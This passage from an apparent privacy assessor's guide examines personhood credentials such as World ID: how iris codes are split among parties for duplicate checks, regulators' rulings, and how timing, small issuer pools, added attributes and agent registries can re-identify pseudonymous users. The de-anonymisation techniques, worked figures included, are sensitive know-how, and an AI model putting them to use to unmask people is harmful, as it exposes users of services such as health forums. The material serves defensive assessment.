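Version 4.0 is therefore safer than the older design against a stolen phone, but probably less safe against a future quantum computer, because cryptographers expect hash functions to hold up much better. If people or AI systems found a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve problem, it would do the same damage on an ordinary computer.

IPTF rates this risk as high because an attacker could record the blinded requests now and decode them later. The published key and the nullifiers are a greater danger, since an attacker who has both doesn't need the requests. Researchers are working on quantum-resistant OPRFs, but switching to one would mean a new key, and so new nullifiers for everybody.

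A service can reduce the harm by deleting nullifiers it no longer needs, such as those from a poll that closed years ago. It can do this only if it kept them on its own servers. World ID lets developers check proofs either on their own servers or on a public blockchain, and nobody can delete a nullifier from a blockchain.

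## Checking what the enrolment records reveal

An issuer can refuse Ruth a second credential only if it keeps some record of the first, so even a system with flawless proofs has enrolment records somewhere. An assessor has to find out what those records contain, who can access them, and whether anything in them can be linked to what a person later did with the credential. If so, someone with access to the records could identify the person behind an account without an AI agent.

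Some issuers keep copies of identity documents or photographs of faces. Others keep a *biometric template*, a string of numbers calculated from a face or an eye. World now splits each template among several organisations, which compare templates without putting them back together.

### Documents and photographs

An issuer that accepts passports can usually detect a second application from the document number, or from the name and date of birth if the holder has renewed the passport. If the issuer also keeps an image of the passport page, an assessor should ask why, because this check doesn't require one.

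In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that intruders had accessed records held by a customer support contractor. The breach may have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, most of whom had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age. The attackers claimed to have more than two million photographs, which Discord denied. Some of the stolen support records also contained usernames, so a thief could link a passport to a pseudonym and read that person's posts.

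Promises to delete data are hard to check. In July 2025, Tea, an American app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, leaked about 13,000 selfies and ID photos. Users had submitted them to verify their accounts, and the privacy policy had said the company would delete them immediately after the check.

From July 2007, South Korean law required large websites to verify people's real identities before letting them post. Sites usually did this with the resident registration number that every citizen has. In July 2011 intruders stole data on about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, both run by SK Communications. That was about seven in ten South Koreans. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, email addresses, and encrypted passwords and registration numbers. Korean sites had often asked members for their real names before 2007, so the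 law was not the only reason the company had this data, but it gave every large site a reason to keep collecting it.

The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It found no clear evidence that the rule had reduced illegal posts, partly because people could move to foreign sites. It also held that the rule discouraged lawful speech.

In China, people can now prove their identity to the state instead of giving their names to platforms. Since July 2025, they have been able to verify themselves through an app run by the Ministry of Public Security and receive a "network number", a string of letters and digits that doesn't contain their name. A platform that accepts the number learns that the ministry has checked the user, but may not ask for the name as well unless a law requires it or the user agrees. The scheme is voluntary, and about six million people had joined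 by May 2025.

Chinese platforms already had to know who their users were, so the scheme could reduce how many companies hold names that a thief could steal. But the ministry can still match every number to a person, so the change offers dissidents almost no protection. The number, like Austria's state-issued pseudonyms, doesn't qualify as a personhood credential. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the plan in 2024 to fitting a monitor to everyone's behaviour online.

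### From an eye to a code

World's Orb photographs both eyes in infrared light. Software applies filters that measure how light and dark change across each iris, and records which of four sectors each result falls into as 0s and 1s. It discards most of the detail so that two photographs taken at slightly different angles still give similar codes.

World's code has 12,800 bits, according to *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a team from TACEO, the Worldcoin Foundation and a third company. A second list, the mask, marks the bits that an eyelash or eyelid has spoiled. To compare two codes, the software calculates the share of unmasked positions where they differ. Codes from unrelated eyes differ in about half of their bits. If the share is below a set threshold, the software treats the codes as coming from the same eye.

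People tilt their heads, so the system repeats the comparison at 31 slightly different rotations for each eye. That makes 62 comparisons with every person already enrolled. With 18 million people enrolled, each newcomer requires about 1.1 billion comparisons.

These small differences between scans create the security problem. A website can store a hash of a password because the user types exactly the same password every time. Two scans of one eye never give exactly the same code, and the hashes of two nearly identical codes have nothing in common. The issuer therefore needs the codes themselves, or a protected form that still lets it measure how similar they are.

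World at first stored the codes unprotected. BayLDA (2025), the Bavarian data protection authority, which leads on World in the EU because the project's European company is in Munich, found that it did so from July 2023 to May 2024. Its decision, dated December 2024, sets out what a thief could have done with them:

- In some cases, rebuild fragments of an iris image, which might reveal a disease such as a melanoma of the eye.
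- Compare the codes with those in another iris database.
- Feed someone's code into a search system as if it belonged to a wanted criminal.

People can't replace their eyes the way they can change a stolen password, so the authority assumed that the codes would need protection for about 80 years.

World replied that the codes carried no names, and that nobody else could produce a matching code without an Orb and its private algorithm. BayLDA answered that the algorithm was a light modification of the standard one, and that a similar code would be enough for a match. It also argued that someone could calculate a code from a sharp enough ordinary photograph. This argument seems weaker, since few photographs online show an iris in detail and brown eyes reveal little of their pattern without infrared light. A second database that links iris scans to names is a more realistic danger. India's national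 identity system, for example, holds such records for more than a billion people. Anyone who had both sets of records could probably put names to stolen codes in bulk.

### Comparing codes that nobody holds

*Secure multiparty computation* (MPC) lets several organisations calculate a result from data that none of them can see in full. The simplified example below uses two organisations and a five-position code. In it, 1 represents a 0 bit, −1 represents a 1 bit and 0 represents a masked bit. All sums keep only the remainder after dividing by 100, so −1 is the same as 99.

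| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Multiplied by the new scan and added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scan | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Ruth's stored code | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Organisation A's share | 37 | 82 | 5 | 61 | 14 | 35 |
| Organisation B's share | 64 | 17 | 94 | 39 | 87 | 67 |

A's share is a list of random numbers, and B's share is whatever must be added to reach Ruth's code. Neither list alone contains any information about her eye. Each organisation multiplies its share by the new scan, position by position, and adds up the results. The two totals add up to 102, which leaves 2, the same answer Ruth's real code gives.

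The 2 is the number of positions that agree minus the number that differ. Four positions are usable, so three agree and one, or 25%, differs. If the threshold were 37.5%, the issuer would treat the newcomer as Ruth and refuse the second credential.

World introduced a two-party system of this kind in May 2024. It protected the stored codes, but both parties still saw each new code unprotected. Both parties were the project's own companies, Tools for Humanity and Worldcoin Europe, and both used Amazon's cloud.

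The next version added a third party and split the codes differently, as Least Authority's *World* (2024) records in a second audit that November. In the protocol Bloemen and colleagues describe, the Orb splits the new code before sending it. The parties must exchange messages to multiply two split numbers, so most of the paper is about reducing this traffic. Rewriting the comparison as one long multiplication cuts the traffic from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes for a million stored codes. The parties also do the threshold test on split numbers, and can combine the results so that they learn only whether the newcomer matched somebody, not whom.

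With eight high-end graphics chips for each party, the system made 4.29 billion comparisons a second, enough to check a newcomer against 18 million people in about a quarter of a second.

The protection depends on two assumptions. The first is that a majority of the parties are honest. If there are three, any two working together could rebuild every code. The second is that all the parties run the agreed software, even if they try to learn from the data. A party that cheated could falsify results and let duplicates through.

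In May 2025 World launched a system it calls *anonymized multi-party computation*, which Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) describes as quantum-secure. The claim is reasonable for the stored shares, because each share on its own is random data, from which even a quantum computer can learn nothing. The iris records may stay safe from quantum attacks for longer than World's nullifiers.

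The operators have changed too. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names them as Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean university KAIST and a research centre at UC Berkeley. The World Foundation and Tools for Humanity run no nodes. This is an improvement on two sister companies using the same cloud. But Nethermind also runs one of the nodes that compute World's nullifiers, so an assessor should check how far the two groups of operators overlap and how many operators it would take to rebuild the codes.

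### Tying the duplicate check to the credential

Correctly checking whether a person has enrolled before doesn't guarantee one credential per person. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a paper from Shenzhen University, describes several ways to cheat in the steps between the check and the credential.

In one attack, an applicant submits their real template for the check, and the system correctly finds no match. The applicant then submits a template of zeros for storage. Because the database does not contain their real template, they can enrol again.

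In another failure, the applicant opens two enrolment sessions at the same time. Both search a database that doesn't yet contain the applicant, so both correctly find no match and issue a credential. The organisation running the database could also quietly drop a new entry. The researchers reproduced these failures in a simplified model of an existing encrypted system, not in a live service.

BioBind sets four conditions to prevent them:

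- The template that the system checks, the one it stores and the one behind the credential must all come from the same scan.
- Each enrolment must add exactly that one template to the database and change nothing else.
- If the database has changed since the check, the session must stop and the applicant must start again.
- The answer to the check must itself be reliable.

The design then permanently ties the credential to the holder's body. Each time the holder uses it, a certified device takes a fresh scan, and the holder's phone or computer proves in zero knowledge that the scan matches the enrolled template. The proof took about two seconds. These checks would stop people from lending or selling credentials, and no central server would see the scan.

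The enrolment station sees the person's face, and the privacy of the system depends on the station deleting the image. Like the issuer of the older World ID, the station can't calculate the holder's pseudonyms later. BioBind has a public mode, in which anyone can link all the uses of a credential, and another in which a proof reveals only a nullifier for each application. An assessor of any product built on this design should ask which mode it uses.

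Cryptography can't correct a mistaken scan. When volunteers tried to fool the face matcher by changing their appearance, 1.8% of attempts to enrol again succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who could try ten times would have about a 17% chance of getting a second credential, so the station has to limit attempts. The 1.8% rate is for faces and shouldn't be applied to irises. The prototype used software keys and a simulated committee, and Wang and colleagues have not yet connected it to a complete encrypted database. They mark three of their conditions as "not established" for World's published protocol, but they didn't audit the live service.

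### What regulators and courts have decided about World

The Bavarian decision covers the technology in the most detail. World had asked for consent to the first scan, but relied on "legitimate interest" for storing the code and comparing later applicants with it. BayLDA ruled that storage and comparison also need explicit consent. It reprimanded the World Foundation for storing unprotected codes, told it to delete the codes and shares collected up to December 13, 2024, and required it to let users have their data erased. It attached penalties to each order, totalling €440,000 if the company ignored all of them.

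World said that a right to erasure would defeat the purpose of the system, because a user banned by a website could delete their code, enrol again and come back. An issuer can't recognise a returning user whose record it has deleted. World did offer deletion for a few weeks in 2024, but then argued that it had no duty to delete the split shares because they weren't personal data.

The orders take effect only when the decision becomes final. BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024) reports that the company intended to appeal. BayLDA left a detailed review of the split storage, and any fine, for later proceedings.

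Elsewhere the disputes have mostly been about consent, payment and collecting too much.

| Place | Decision |
|---|---|
| Spain | In March 2024 the AEPD ordered World to stop collecting data for up to three months, and a court refused to suspend the order |
| Hong Kong | In May 2024 the privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning faces and irises |
| South Korea | In September 2024 the privacy regulator fined the World Foundation and Tools for Humanity a total of about 1.1 billion won, or some $830,000 |
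| Brazil | In January 2025 the regulator banned payment for scans, because money could make consent less than free |
| Kenya | In May 2025 the High Court found that World had used inducements to get consent and had not properly assessed the risks |
| Colombia | In October 2025 the regulator ordered it to close and delete its data |
| Thailand | In November 2025 the regulator ordered it to delete the iris data of about 1.2 million people |

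Hong Kong's regulator, the PCPD, made ten undercover visits to six premises and then entered them with court warrants, as Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong orders crypto project Worldcoin to halt operations in city* (2024) reported. The PCPD objected that World could check that someone was human without collecting images of their face, and that World kept data for up to ten years. World had scanned 8,302 people in Hong Kong.

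Yoti, a British identity company, is in the same position as World. Burt (2026), in *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security*, reports that the AEPD fined Yoti €950,000. The company has appealed and, in the meantime, withdrawn its app from Spain.

These rulings are weak evidence about re-identification. They show that many regulators distrust how World recruits people, but they don't establish that anyone has traced a World ID user to an account.

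### When a split code counts as personal data

EU data protection law applies only to *personal data*, meaning information about someone who can be identified. If a split code weren't personal data, World would owe its users far less and would have no duty to erase the code.

BayLDA gave two reasons for treating the shares as personal data. First, World could put them back together. The two companies that held them worked on the World Foundation's instructions, and the Foundation could waive the contractual penalty for merging them. Second, the shares exist solely to tell one person from everyone else. BayLDA considers it contradictory to use data to recognise people and then call the data anonymous.

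In September 2025, nine months after that decision, the EU's highest court ruled on a related question. The Single Resolution Board, which winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and sent them, without names, to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor said that the board should have told these people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

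The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collected their data could identify them when it collected the data, so the Single Resolution Board still had to inform them.

The ruling could help a university that holds one random share of an iris code and can't get the others. It would probably help the World Foundation much less, because the project scans people's eyes itself and still learns from the system whether each new eye matches an old one. However, BayLDA said the answer might be different if an independent party held some of the shares on its own authority. An assessor should therefore check whether the current operators' contracts let them refuse an instruction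 from World.

The same reasoning applies to Ruth's pseudonym at the forum. Whether F204 identifies her depends partly on how much time and money the forum would need to identify her with the technology available. A forum could once argue that it had no realistic way to find out who its users were, but that argument is weaker now that an agent can sometimes do it for $1 to $4. AI may therefore be turning some pseudonymous records into personal data even though the records haven't changed.

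In November 2025 the Commission tried to settle the question by proposing to write the holder's point of view into the legal definition of personal data. By February 2026 the member states' draft had removed the change, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). Barczentewicz, who had supported the change, complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the May draft kept the idea only in a non-binding explanatory passage.

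The Council of the EU announced the governments' agreed position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The governments would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing definition applies until those negotiations end.

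The May draft also made an exception for biometric checks, but only those that compare a person with their own template, under their sole control. BioBind's later scans might qualify, but a duplicate check wouldn't, because it compares each newcomer with everybody.

### What a leak would expose

| What leaks | What it reveals by itself | What else a thief needs to find the person's accounts |
|---|---|---|
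| Documents that a service kept with the account | The name and the account together | Nothing |
| Documents that a separate issuer kept | That a named person enrolled | Something that links enrolment to use, such as stored signatures or a log |
| A state's list of names and pseudonyms | The name behind every pseudonym on the list | The platforms' records, to see what each person did |
| Unprotected iris codes | That somebody with this eye enrolled | A name from another iris database, and a link from the code to the credential |
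| One share of split codes | Nothing about the eye | Enough other shares, and then everything in the row above |

A leak from World's iris records alone would therefore show who had enrolled but not what they had done. Enrolment can still be sensitive where the state has banned the project or few people hold the credential.

World told the Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA, that it didn't link iris codes to World IDs. But BayLDA found that the code and the holder's public key reached the same servers during enrolment, so the two were together at least briefly. If the database stored codes in order of arrival, that order could be enough to match them with the public list of World IDs, which shows when each one was added. An assessor should ask whether the issuer shuffles its records and how precisely it timestamps them.

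A thief would still need the secret on Ruth's phone (with the older World ID) or the nullifier nodes' key (with version 4.0) to link her entry on the public list to her accounts.

Account recovery is worth checking for the same reason. If an issuer can restore Ruth's old credential using only a new scan of her eye, it must have kept a link between her eye scan and that credential.

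## Checking the traces left around each proof

A proof that reveals nothing about its holder is still sent over a network from a particular phone at a particular time, which leaves traces with the service that receives it and with other parties. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Architecture* (2023), a draft of the standard for blind-signed tokens, notes that a service receiving a token also knows the time, the visitor's internet address and its own name.

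| Who | What they can see besides the proof |
|---|---|
| The service | The time, the visitor's internet address and browser, and the issuer and type of credential it asked for |
| The nodes that compute World's nullifiers | The time, the service's identifier and, unless a relay hides it, the phone's internet address |
| The maker of the app | Whatever the app reports back, such as crashes and usage |
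| The maker of the phone | That the phone asked for a device check, if the system requires one |
| The issuer | The time and address at enrolment, and again whenever the phone fetches new credentials |
| Anybody | Payments and proofs on a public blockchain |

Some of these traces would exist even without a credential. The forum receives Ruth's internet address on every visit, and the dating app may receive the same one. An assessor should concentrate on the traces that the system adds, such as connections to servers that her phone would not otherwise contact.

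### What the app and the phone send

An assessor can record an app's traffic while it makes proofs and search for anything that stays the same from one proof to the next. *Is Your Wallet Snitching On You?* (Torres, Willi and Shinde, 2023) reports a similar test of the traffic from 100 cryptocurrency wallets and 616 apps that connect to wallets. It found that 13 wallets and 211 apps sent the user's wallet address to outside companies. An analytics company that receives the same address from several apps can combine their data about the user.

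Device checks can create a similar identifier. In the private mode of BioBind, the face-scanning design from Shenzhen University, Wang and colleagues left out a counter that each scanning device would otherwise publish, because it would identify the device. As a result, only the device itself can limit how many attempts someone makes in this mode.

### Matching by the clock

Suppose Ruth reaches the forum through a VPN, which hides her internet address, but the World app on her phone contacts the nodes over her home connection. Her account, F204, is visible to the forum and her address is visible to the nodes, but neither has both. Someone who can watch both the forum and the nodes may be able to link the account to the address just by matching the times of the two connections.

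If each of the 18 million Orb-verified holders makes one proof a day, about 208 proofs fall in any one second (18,000,000 ÷ 86,400). When F204 logs in, the observer records the 208 or so addresses that contacted the nodes in that second. The observer does the same when F204 logs in the next day, and keeps only the addresses on both lists. Each of the other 207 addresses had a 1 in 86,400 chance of appearing on the second list, so on average 0.0024 wrong addresses remain, and more than 99 times out of 100 only Ruth's address is left.

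The calculation assumes that proofs are spread evenly over the day and that every holder keeps the same address. Changing addresses affect the result much more than uneven timing does. Even if the other 207 people always logged in during the same hour as Ruth, there would be only about a 6% chance that one of them matched her twice. But mobile networks often give a phone a new address and let many customers share the same address, and an observer who can't recognise returning phones can't rule anybody out.

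People now make far fewer than one proof a day. World's totals for April to July 2026 suggest about three proofs a second, so the observer would have to pick Ruth out of about three people instead of 208. She would be safer if the forum asked for a proof only when she signed up, because the observer would then get only one chance to match her.

The nodes receive more information than somebody watching encrypted traffic would, because World's code puts the service's identifier in each request. If the forum had 50,000 logins a day, an average of 0.6 other people would log in during the same second as Ruth, so after one login hers would be the only address on the list more than half the time. A node that kept its records could also list the addresses that use an epilepsy forum, without the forum's help. Ordinary login providers have the same weakness. The nodes receive an internet address instead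 of a named account, but an internet provider can usually match an address to a customer.

### Relays, delays and proofs made in advance

A relay passes on encrypted requests for other people. In Oblivious HTTP, an IETF protocol, the relay knows the sender's address but can't read the request, while the server can read the request but doesn't learn who sent it, as http.dev's *Oblivious HTTP* explains. With a relay in front of them, the nodes would see about 208 requests a second with no addresses attached, and the crowd would never shrink. An assessor still needs to know who runs the relay, because it would see addresses and times and could make the same match if it worked with the forum.

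World uses relays for some of its traffic. *walletkit-core 0.19.0* on docs.rs, part of World's published wallet software, includes a relay address for each region. The code in *world-id-authenticator 0.9.0*, also on docs.rs, gives an "indexer" and a "gateway" as examples of servers reached through the relay. Neither is one of the nodes that compute nullifiers, so an assessor should ask whether requests to those nodes also go through a relay.

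The older World ID had a similar weakness. To prove her entry was on the public list, Ruth's phone had to request the hashes leading from that entry to the root from a server. World DAO acknowledges that this request can leak her internet address. It suggests hiding the request in a mixnet, which shuffles many people's messages together, or using a technique that lets a server return data without learning which data was requested.

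Delays make the observer's clock less useful. The table shows how many wrong addresses would remain on average, with the same assumptions as before.

| How closely the observer can match times | After one login | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 second | 208 | 0.002 | Almost none |
| Within 10 seconds | 2,083 | 0.24 | Almost none |
| Within 1 minute | 12,500 | 9 | 0.006 |
| Within 1 hour | 750,000 | 31,250 | 1,302 |

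A ten-second delay barely helps, and few people will wait longer than that to log in. With an hour's delay, the observer would need to watch about six logins.

Preparing proofs in advance works much better. If every phone collects a day's supply of blind-signed tokens at a random time, whether or not its owner will need them, any phone that collected tokens that day could have produced a given login. The observer can then rule out only the phones that were switched off or offline. If a random 2% of phones missed collection each day, the observer would need more than two years of daily logins to narrow 18 million phones down to one.

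The IETF requires this kind of separation, or an anonymising service, when one organisation checks users, signs their tokens and also runs the website. It also says such an organisation should not use checks that identify people, such as account logins.

World ID 4.0 seems to rule out preparing in advance. Each request to the nodes needs the service's signature and a number nobody has used before, and the nodes refuse requests whose timestamps are too old.

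### Issuers with few members

Suppose a housing cooperative in Ruth's city gives each of its 2,000 members a personhood credential that the forum accepts. If Ruth uses this credential and the proof shows who issued it, her anonymity set has at most 2,000 people, however good the cryptography is.

Her posts then narrow the search. Using the earlier invented figures, 1 person in 150 is a nurse, 1 in 20 was born in the right two years, and 1 in 2 is married with school-age children. Among 18 million holders, about 3,000 people would fit all three facts. Among the cooperative's 2,000 members, the expected number of others who fit is 0.33, so there is a 72% chance that Ruth is the only one. Anyone with the membership list could start by searching her neighbours' names instead of the whole internet.

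Matching by time is also easier when there are few members. If the cooperative ran its own servers and each member made one proof a day, a proof would arrive every 43 seconds on average. The time of a single login would then usually be enough to find the address behind it.

Letting users choose an issuer doesn't solve the problem, because the IETF notes that the choice can reveal something about them. If Ruth also had an Orb-verified World ID, she would be much better off using it, but she would have to know that. A service could instead accept only issuers above a minimum size, or use a proof that hides which of the accepted issuers signed the credential.

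### One more attribute each time

A service can also shrink the crowd gradually by asking for a little more information each year. This example starts with a credential that has 18 million holders, and the shares are invented.

| What the forum asks for | Share who would give Ruth's answer | Holders who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| A real and unique person | Everyone | 18,000,000 |
| Over 18 | 9 in 10 | 16,200,000 |
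| Country | 1 in 20 | 810,000 |
| Region, to suggest local support groups | 1 in 10 | 81,000 |
| Year of birth | 1 in 50 | 1,620 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 810 |
| Works in health care | 1 in 15 | 54 |

Each request looks modest on its own, and Ruth's phone would probably ask her to approve only the new one. But the forum can store all her answers under F204, and together they narrow her down to one of 54 people. The assessor should ask for every request the service has ever made and find out whether it deletes old answers. If Ruth refuses a new question, she may lose an account with years of posts, and the one-account rule may prevent her from opening another.

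The IETF warns that combining checks has the same effect. Of the people who have solved a CAPTCHA in the past day, only some also hold a valid account and own a trusted device. Each check narrows down who the user could be, even though it contains no personal details.

Some systems require services to register before they can ask for a proof. World's nodes, for instance, refuse requests from unregistered services. Registration controls who can ask, but it limits how much they can ask for only if the register also records which attributes each service may request.

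### Wallets and public records

A draft design for World Chain, World's public blockchain, shows how a proof can link wallets that were previously unconnected. The design would pay part of verified people's transaction fees. In each period, perhaps a month, a holder would prove that they are a unique person and list the wallets that may use the allowance. According to World Chain, the record would hold the nullifier, the wallets and the types of credential the holder used. If Ruth listed both the wallet that receives her salary and one she uses anonymously, anybody could see that they belonged to the same person.

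She would get a new nullifier each period, and nobody could link it to the old one from the nullifiers alone. But according to the draft, listing the same wallet again would reveal the connection. BioBind has a related weakness even in its private mode. Wang and colleagues say the holder must submit each transaction because their software doesn't yet let anyone else do it. The wallet that submits the proof therefore appears next to the nullifier, and the payments that funded the wallet are also public.

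Studies of private payments show how often people make this kind of mistake. Tornado Cash, a service for making payments on the Ethereum blockchain harder to trace, uses the same basic method as the older World ID. People deposit a fixed sum with a commitment, and later withdraw it to another wallet using a nullifier and a zero-knowledge proof. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2023) reports that mistakes such as using one wallet for both steps, or sending money directly between the two wallets, reduced the average anonymity set by 27% on Tornado Cash and by 46% on Typhoon Network, a similar service.

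A 27% cut is small for a typical user, who would still be hidden among 730 people out of 1,000. But the average includes people who withdrew to the same wallet they had deposited from, and they had almost no anonymity.

Quesnelle (2017), in *On the linkability of Zcash transactions*, matched 31.5% of the coins sent to hidden addresses in the cryptocurrency Zcash with later withdrawals. He did this without breaking any cryptography, by looking for nearly identical amounts going in and coming out, especially close together in time. Some of those matches may be coincidences.

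### When software acts for the holder

People increasingly want AI agents to shop, book and browse for them, and websites want to know whether a thousand agents represent a thousand people or one. When Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026, 1.6 million agents registered within days and nobody could tell how many people were behind them, according to *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026).

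In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which lets a verified person register one or more agents under their World ID. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes the process. The person registers the agent's wallet in AgentBook, a public smart contract that links wallets to verified people. The agent signs its requests with the wallet's key, and the service receiving them looks up the wallet in AgentBook.

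AgentBook doesn't give the person's name. But the code that Pico (2026), in *Human-Verified Agent Email*, published for an agent email service shows that the lookup returns a "human ID". The lookup takes the wallet's address and the name of the blockchain, not the name of the service, so every service appears to get the same ID for the same person. Suppose Ruth registers three agents, each with its own wallet:

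| What the agent does | Wallet | Human ID | What the website knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on the epilepsy forum | A1 | H501 | What she writes about her seizures |
| Books her flights | B2 | H501 | Her name and passport number |
| Orders her groceries | C3 | H501 | Her home address |

The human ID is a global identifier, like the number 7731 in the first example of Ruth's accounts. Separate wallets don't protect her, because AgentBook puts them all under H501.

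According to AlexaBlockchain, World's developer documents say that a service can count usage per person for each part of its site, so that all of one person's agents share an allowance. This doesn't require a global identifier, because a pseudonym specific to that service and shared by the person's agents would be enough.

Payments add another trace. AgentKit works with x402, a system agents use to pay for services in digital dollars on a public blockchain. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents to use, says that an agent can use the same wallet to pay and to prove that a person is behind it. Customers can also use separate wallets, which is better for privacy. Websites the agent visits through Browserbase see only that the browser is verified, not the wallet or the World ID. Browserbase receives the wallet's address and runs the browser, so it could record where each person's agents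 go.

World has since made AgentKit easier to use with popular agents such as Claude Code and Codex. People connect their World ID through the ToolRouter interface and create a key for the agent, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. An assessor should ask what ToolRouter records. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World also began offering agent verification to banks in October. If the banking tools use the same AgentBook entries, a bank could link a human ID to a name.

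Agents also make it easier to match proofs by time. A person might log in once a day, but an agent working for them could prove that a person backs it a hundred times a day, and each proof gives an observer another chance to find a match.

### What other agent schemes disclose

ERC-8004 is a public registry that lists agents with their public keys and the web addresses where others can reach them, as Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* explains. It doesn't check whether a person is behind an agent. The registry is meant to be searchable, and Base's *Agent registration* presents the reputation an agent builds there as a benefit. But the same record also links the agent's activity to a single identifier, which matters if its owner wants to stay anonymous.

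Self Protocol's *Self Agent ID* ties each agent to a person through a zero-knowledge proof based on a passport, and records the result as a non-transferable token on a blockchain. Services can limit the number of agents per person, so the system must have some way to detect that several agents share an owner. The assessor should find out whether only the service can see this or everyone can.

Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, is developing Human Principal, which would let services verify the specific person behind an agent's action. According to UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?*, users would get one proof, tied to their device, that works across products. This may suit an employer that needs to hold someone responsible, but it would be a poor choice for Ruth's forum.

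The IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026) proposes a way for an agent to prove that its authority came from a person and that no agent in the chain had given itself more. Services could check this without contacting anyone else, so neither the issuer nor a central server would learn which services the agent used. But if the agent showed every service the same signed delegation, the services could match the signatures, as they could with an ordinary signed credential.

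## Judging the one-account rule against the alternatives

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (June 2025) that limiting everyone to one identity is harmful even if the cryptography works perfectly. His examples are World ID and passport-based proofs. An assessor who has found no fault in a system's proofs, records or traces still has to address his objection, and then ask whether services would otherwise use something worse.

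### Spare names and forced disclosure

Services could let each credential holder have several unlinked accounts, but Buterin expects social media companies to do what suits them and store only one identifier per user. He estimates that an average person today can easily get about five Google accounts, and many people keep one social media account for the public and another for friends. If a site allowed only one account per person, everything a person did there would be linked.

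Buterin also worries about coercion. In the design he describes, which is essentially that of the older World ID, anyone who gets a holder's secret can identify all of that person's accounts. A government could demand the secret. He notes that the United States has started to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that employers could make full disclosure a condition of a job. Someone with ordinary accounts can leave one off the list, but a holder who gives up the secret can't hide any.

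The one-account rule also makes mistakes more harmful. Stateless people have no passport, an injury can make a biometric scan fail, and people with two nationalities can get two identities. A hostile intelligence agency could print millions of fake passports. Zero-knowledge proofs don't solve any of these problems.

### What a forced sign-up reveals

World has since addressed part of the objection. Buterin himself suggested that the holder and the service could compute each identifier together, so the holder could not prove which account was theirs without the service's help. He thought this would make coercion harder but not impossible. World ID 4.0, released ten months later, has no single secret to hand over, and its nodes reject requests that the service has not signed.

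But the one-account rule gives a coercer another way to find out whether someone has an account. Suppose a border officer makes Ruth sign up to the epilepsy forum on her own phone. If the forum refuses under the rule, he learns that she already has an account. Better cryptography would not help, because the rule requires the refusal. Without the rule, she could open a new account in front of him and he would learn nothing.

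| The forum's rule | Accounts Ruth can have at once | What a forced sign-up shows | How often a banned user can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account for life | One | Whether she has an account | Never |
| Three unlinked accounts per credential | Three | How many of the three she has used | Twice |
| One account, with a new pseudonym each year | One | Whether she has joined this year | Once a year |
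| One account per credential, from any of five issuers | Up to five | Whether she has used the credentials the officer knows about | Up to four times |

Buterin's objection is therefore strongest against a single account for life. Raising the limit to a fixed number gives Ruth spare names but little protection from the officer. Buterin points out that a coercer who knows people have five identities can demand all five. Accepting several issuers protects her better, because the officer doesn't know how many credentials she has.

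A looser limit would still prevent much of the abuse that a strict one does. If a site accepted two issuers and allowed three accounts for each, Ruth could have six, about as many as Buterin thinks people can get from Google. Someone who wanted 10,000 accounts would need 1,667 accomplices, compared with 10,000 under the strict rule.

However, attackers can pay accomplices. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people, which found that jobs such as credential fraud paid a median of $25. At that price, 10,000 accounts would cost about $250,000 under the strict rule and $42,000 under the looser one. The difference may matter to a site that runs elections, but probably not to a support forum. Even a strict limit can fail in this way. On Idena, an early proof-of-personhood network, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of accounts by May 2022. Most of the hidden pools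 of accounts belonged to operators who, at best, paid people for access to their keys.

Europe's digital wallet, by contrast, currently can't limit people to one pseudonym per service. According to Porcelli, its planners have kept this limit as a requirement and consider it necessary in the long run. Ruth could therefore lose her spare names in a later wallet update, even if the forum changed nothing.

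### Many kinds of identity

Buterin still wants some limits. He considers charging for accounts, as the Something Awful forum did with a $10 fee that banned users lost, but thinks money alone gives rich people too much influence. Someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes and also gains ten times as much from each vote, so their benefit is 100 times larger. He concludes that N identities should cost N² units. If one cost $1, three would cost $9 and 10,000 would cost $100 million.

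To charge Ruth more for her third identity than for her first, however, a system would have to know that she already had two, and an anonymous system should avoid linking her identities. Buterin admits that the ideal is hard to achieve and proposes *plural identity* as the nearest practical substitute. In one version, services accept many unrelated kinds of ID, such as passports, Google accounts and World IDs. Most people have a few of these, and each additional one takes more effort to get, so nobody has to keep count.

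In the other version, members of a community vouch for each other, which has been hard to use in practice. *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust* (2025) reviews such systems and reports that users of BrightID, which relies on social connections, complained that they couldn't connect with enough people. Users who had not set up recovery contacts could lose their accounts and have to start again.

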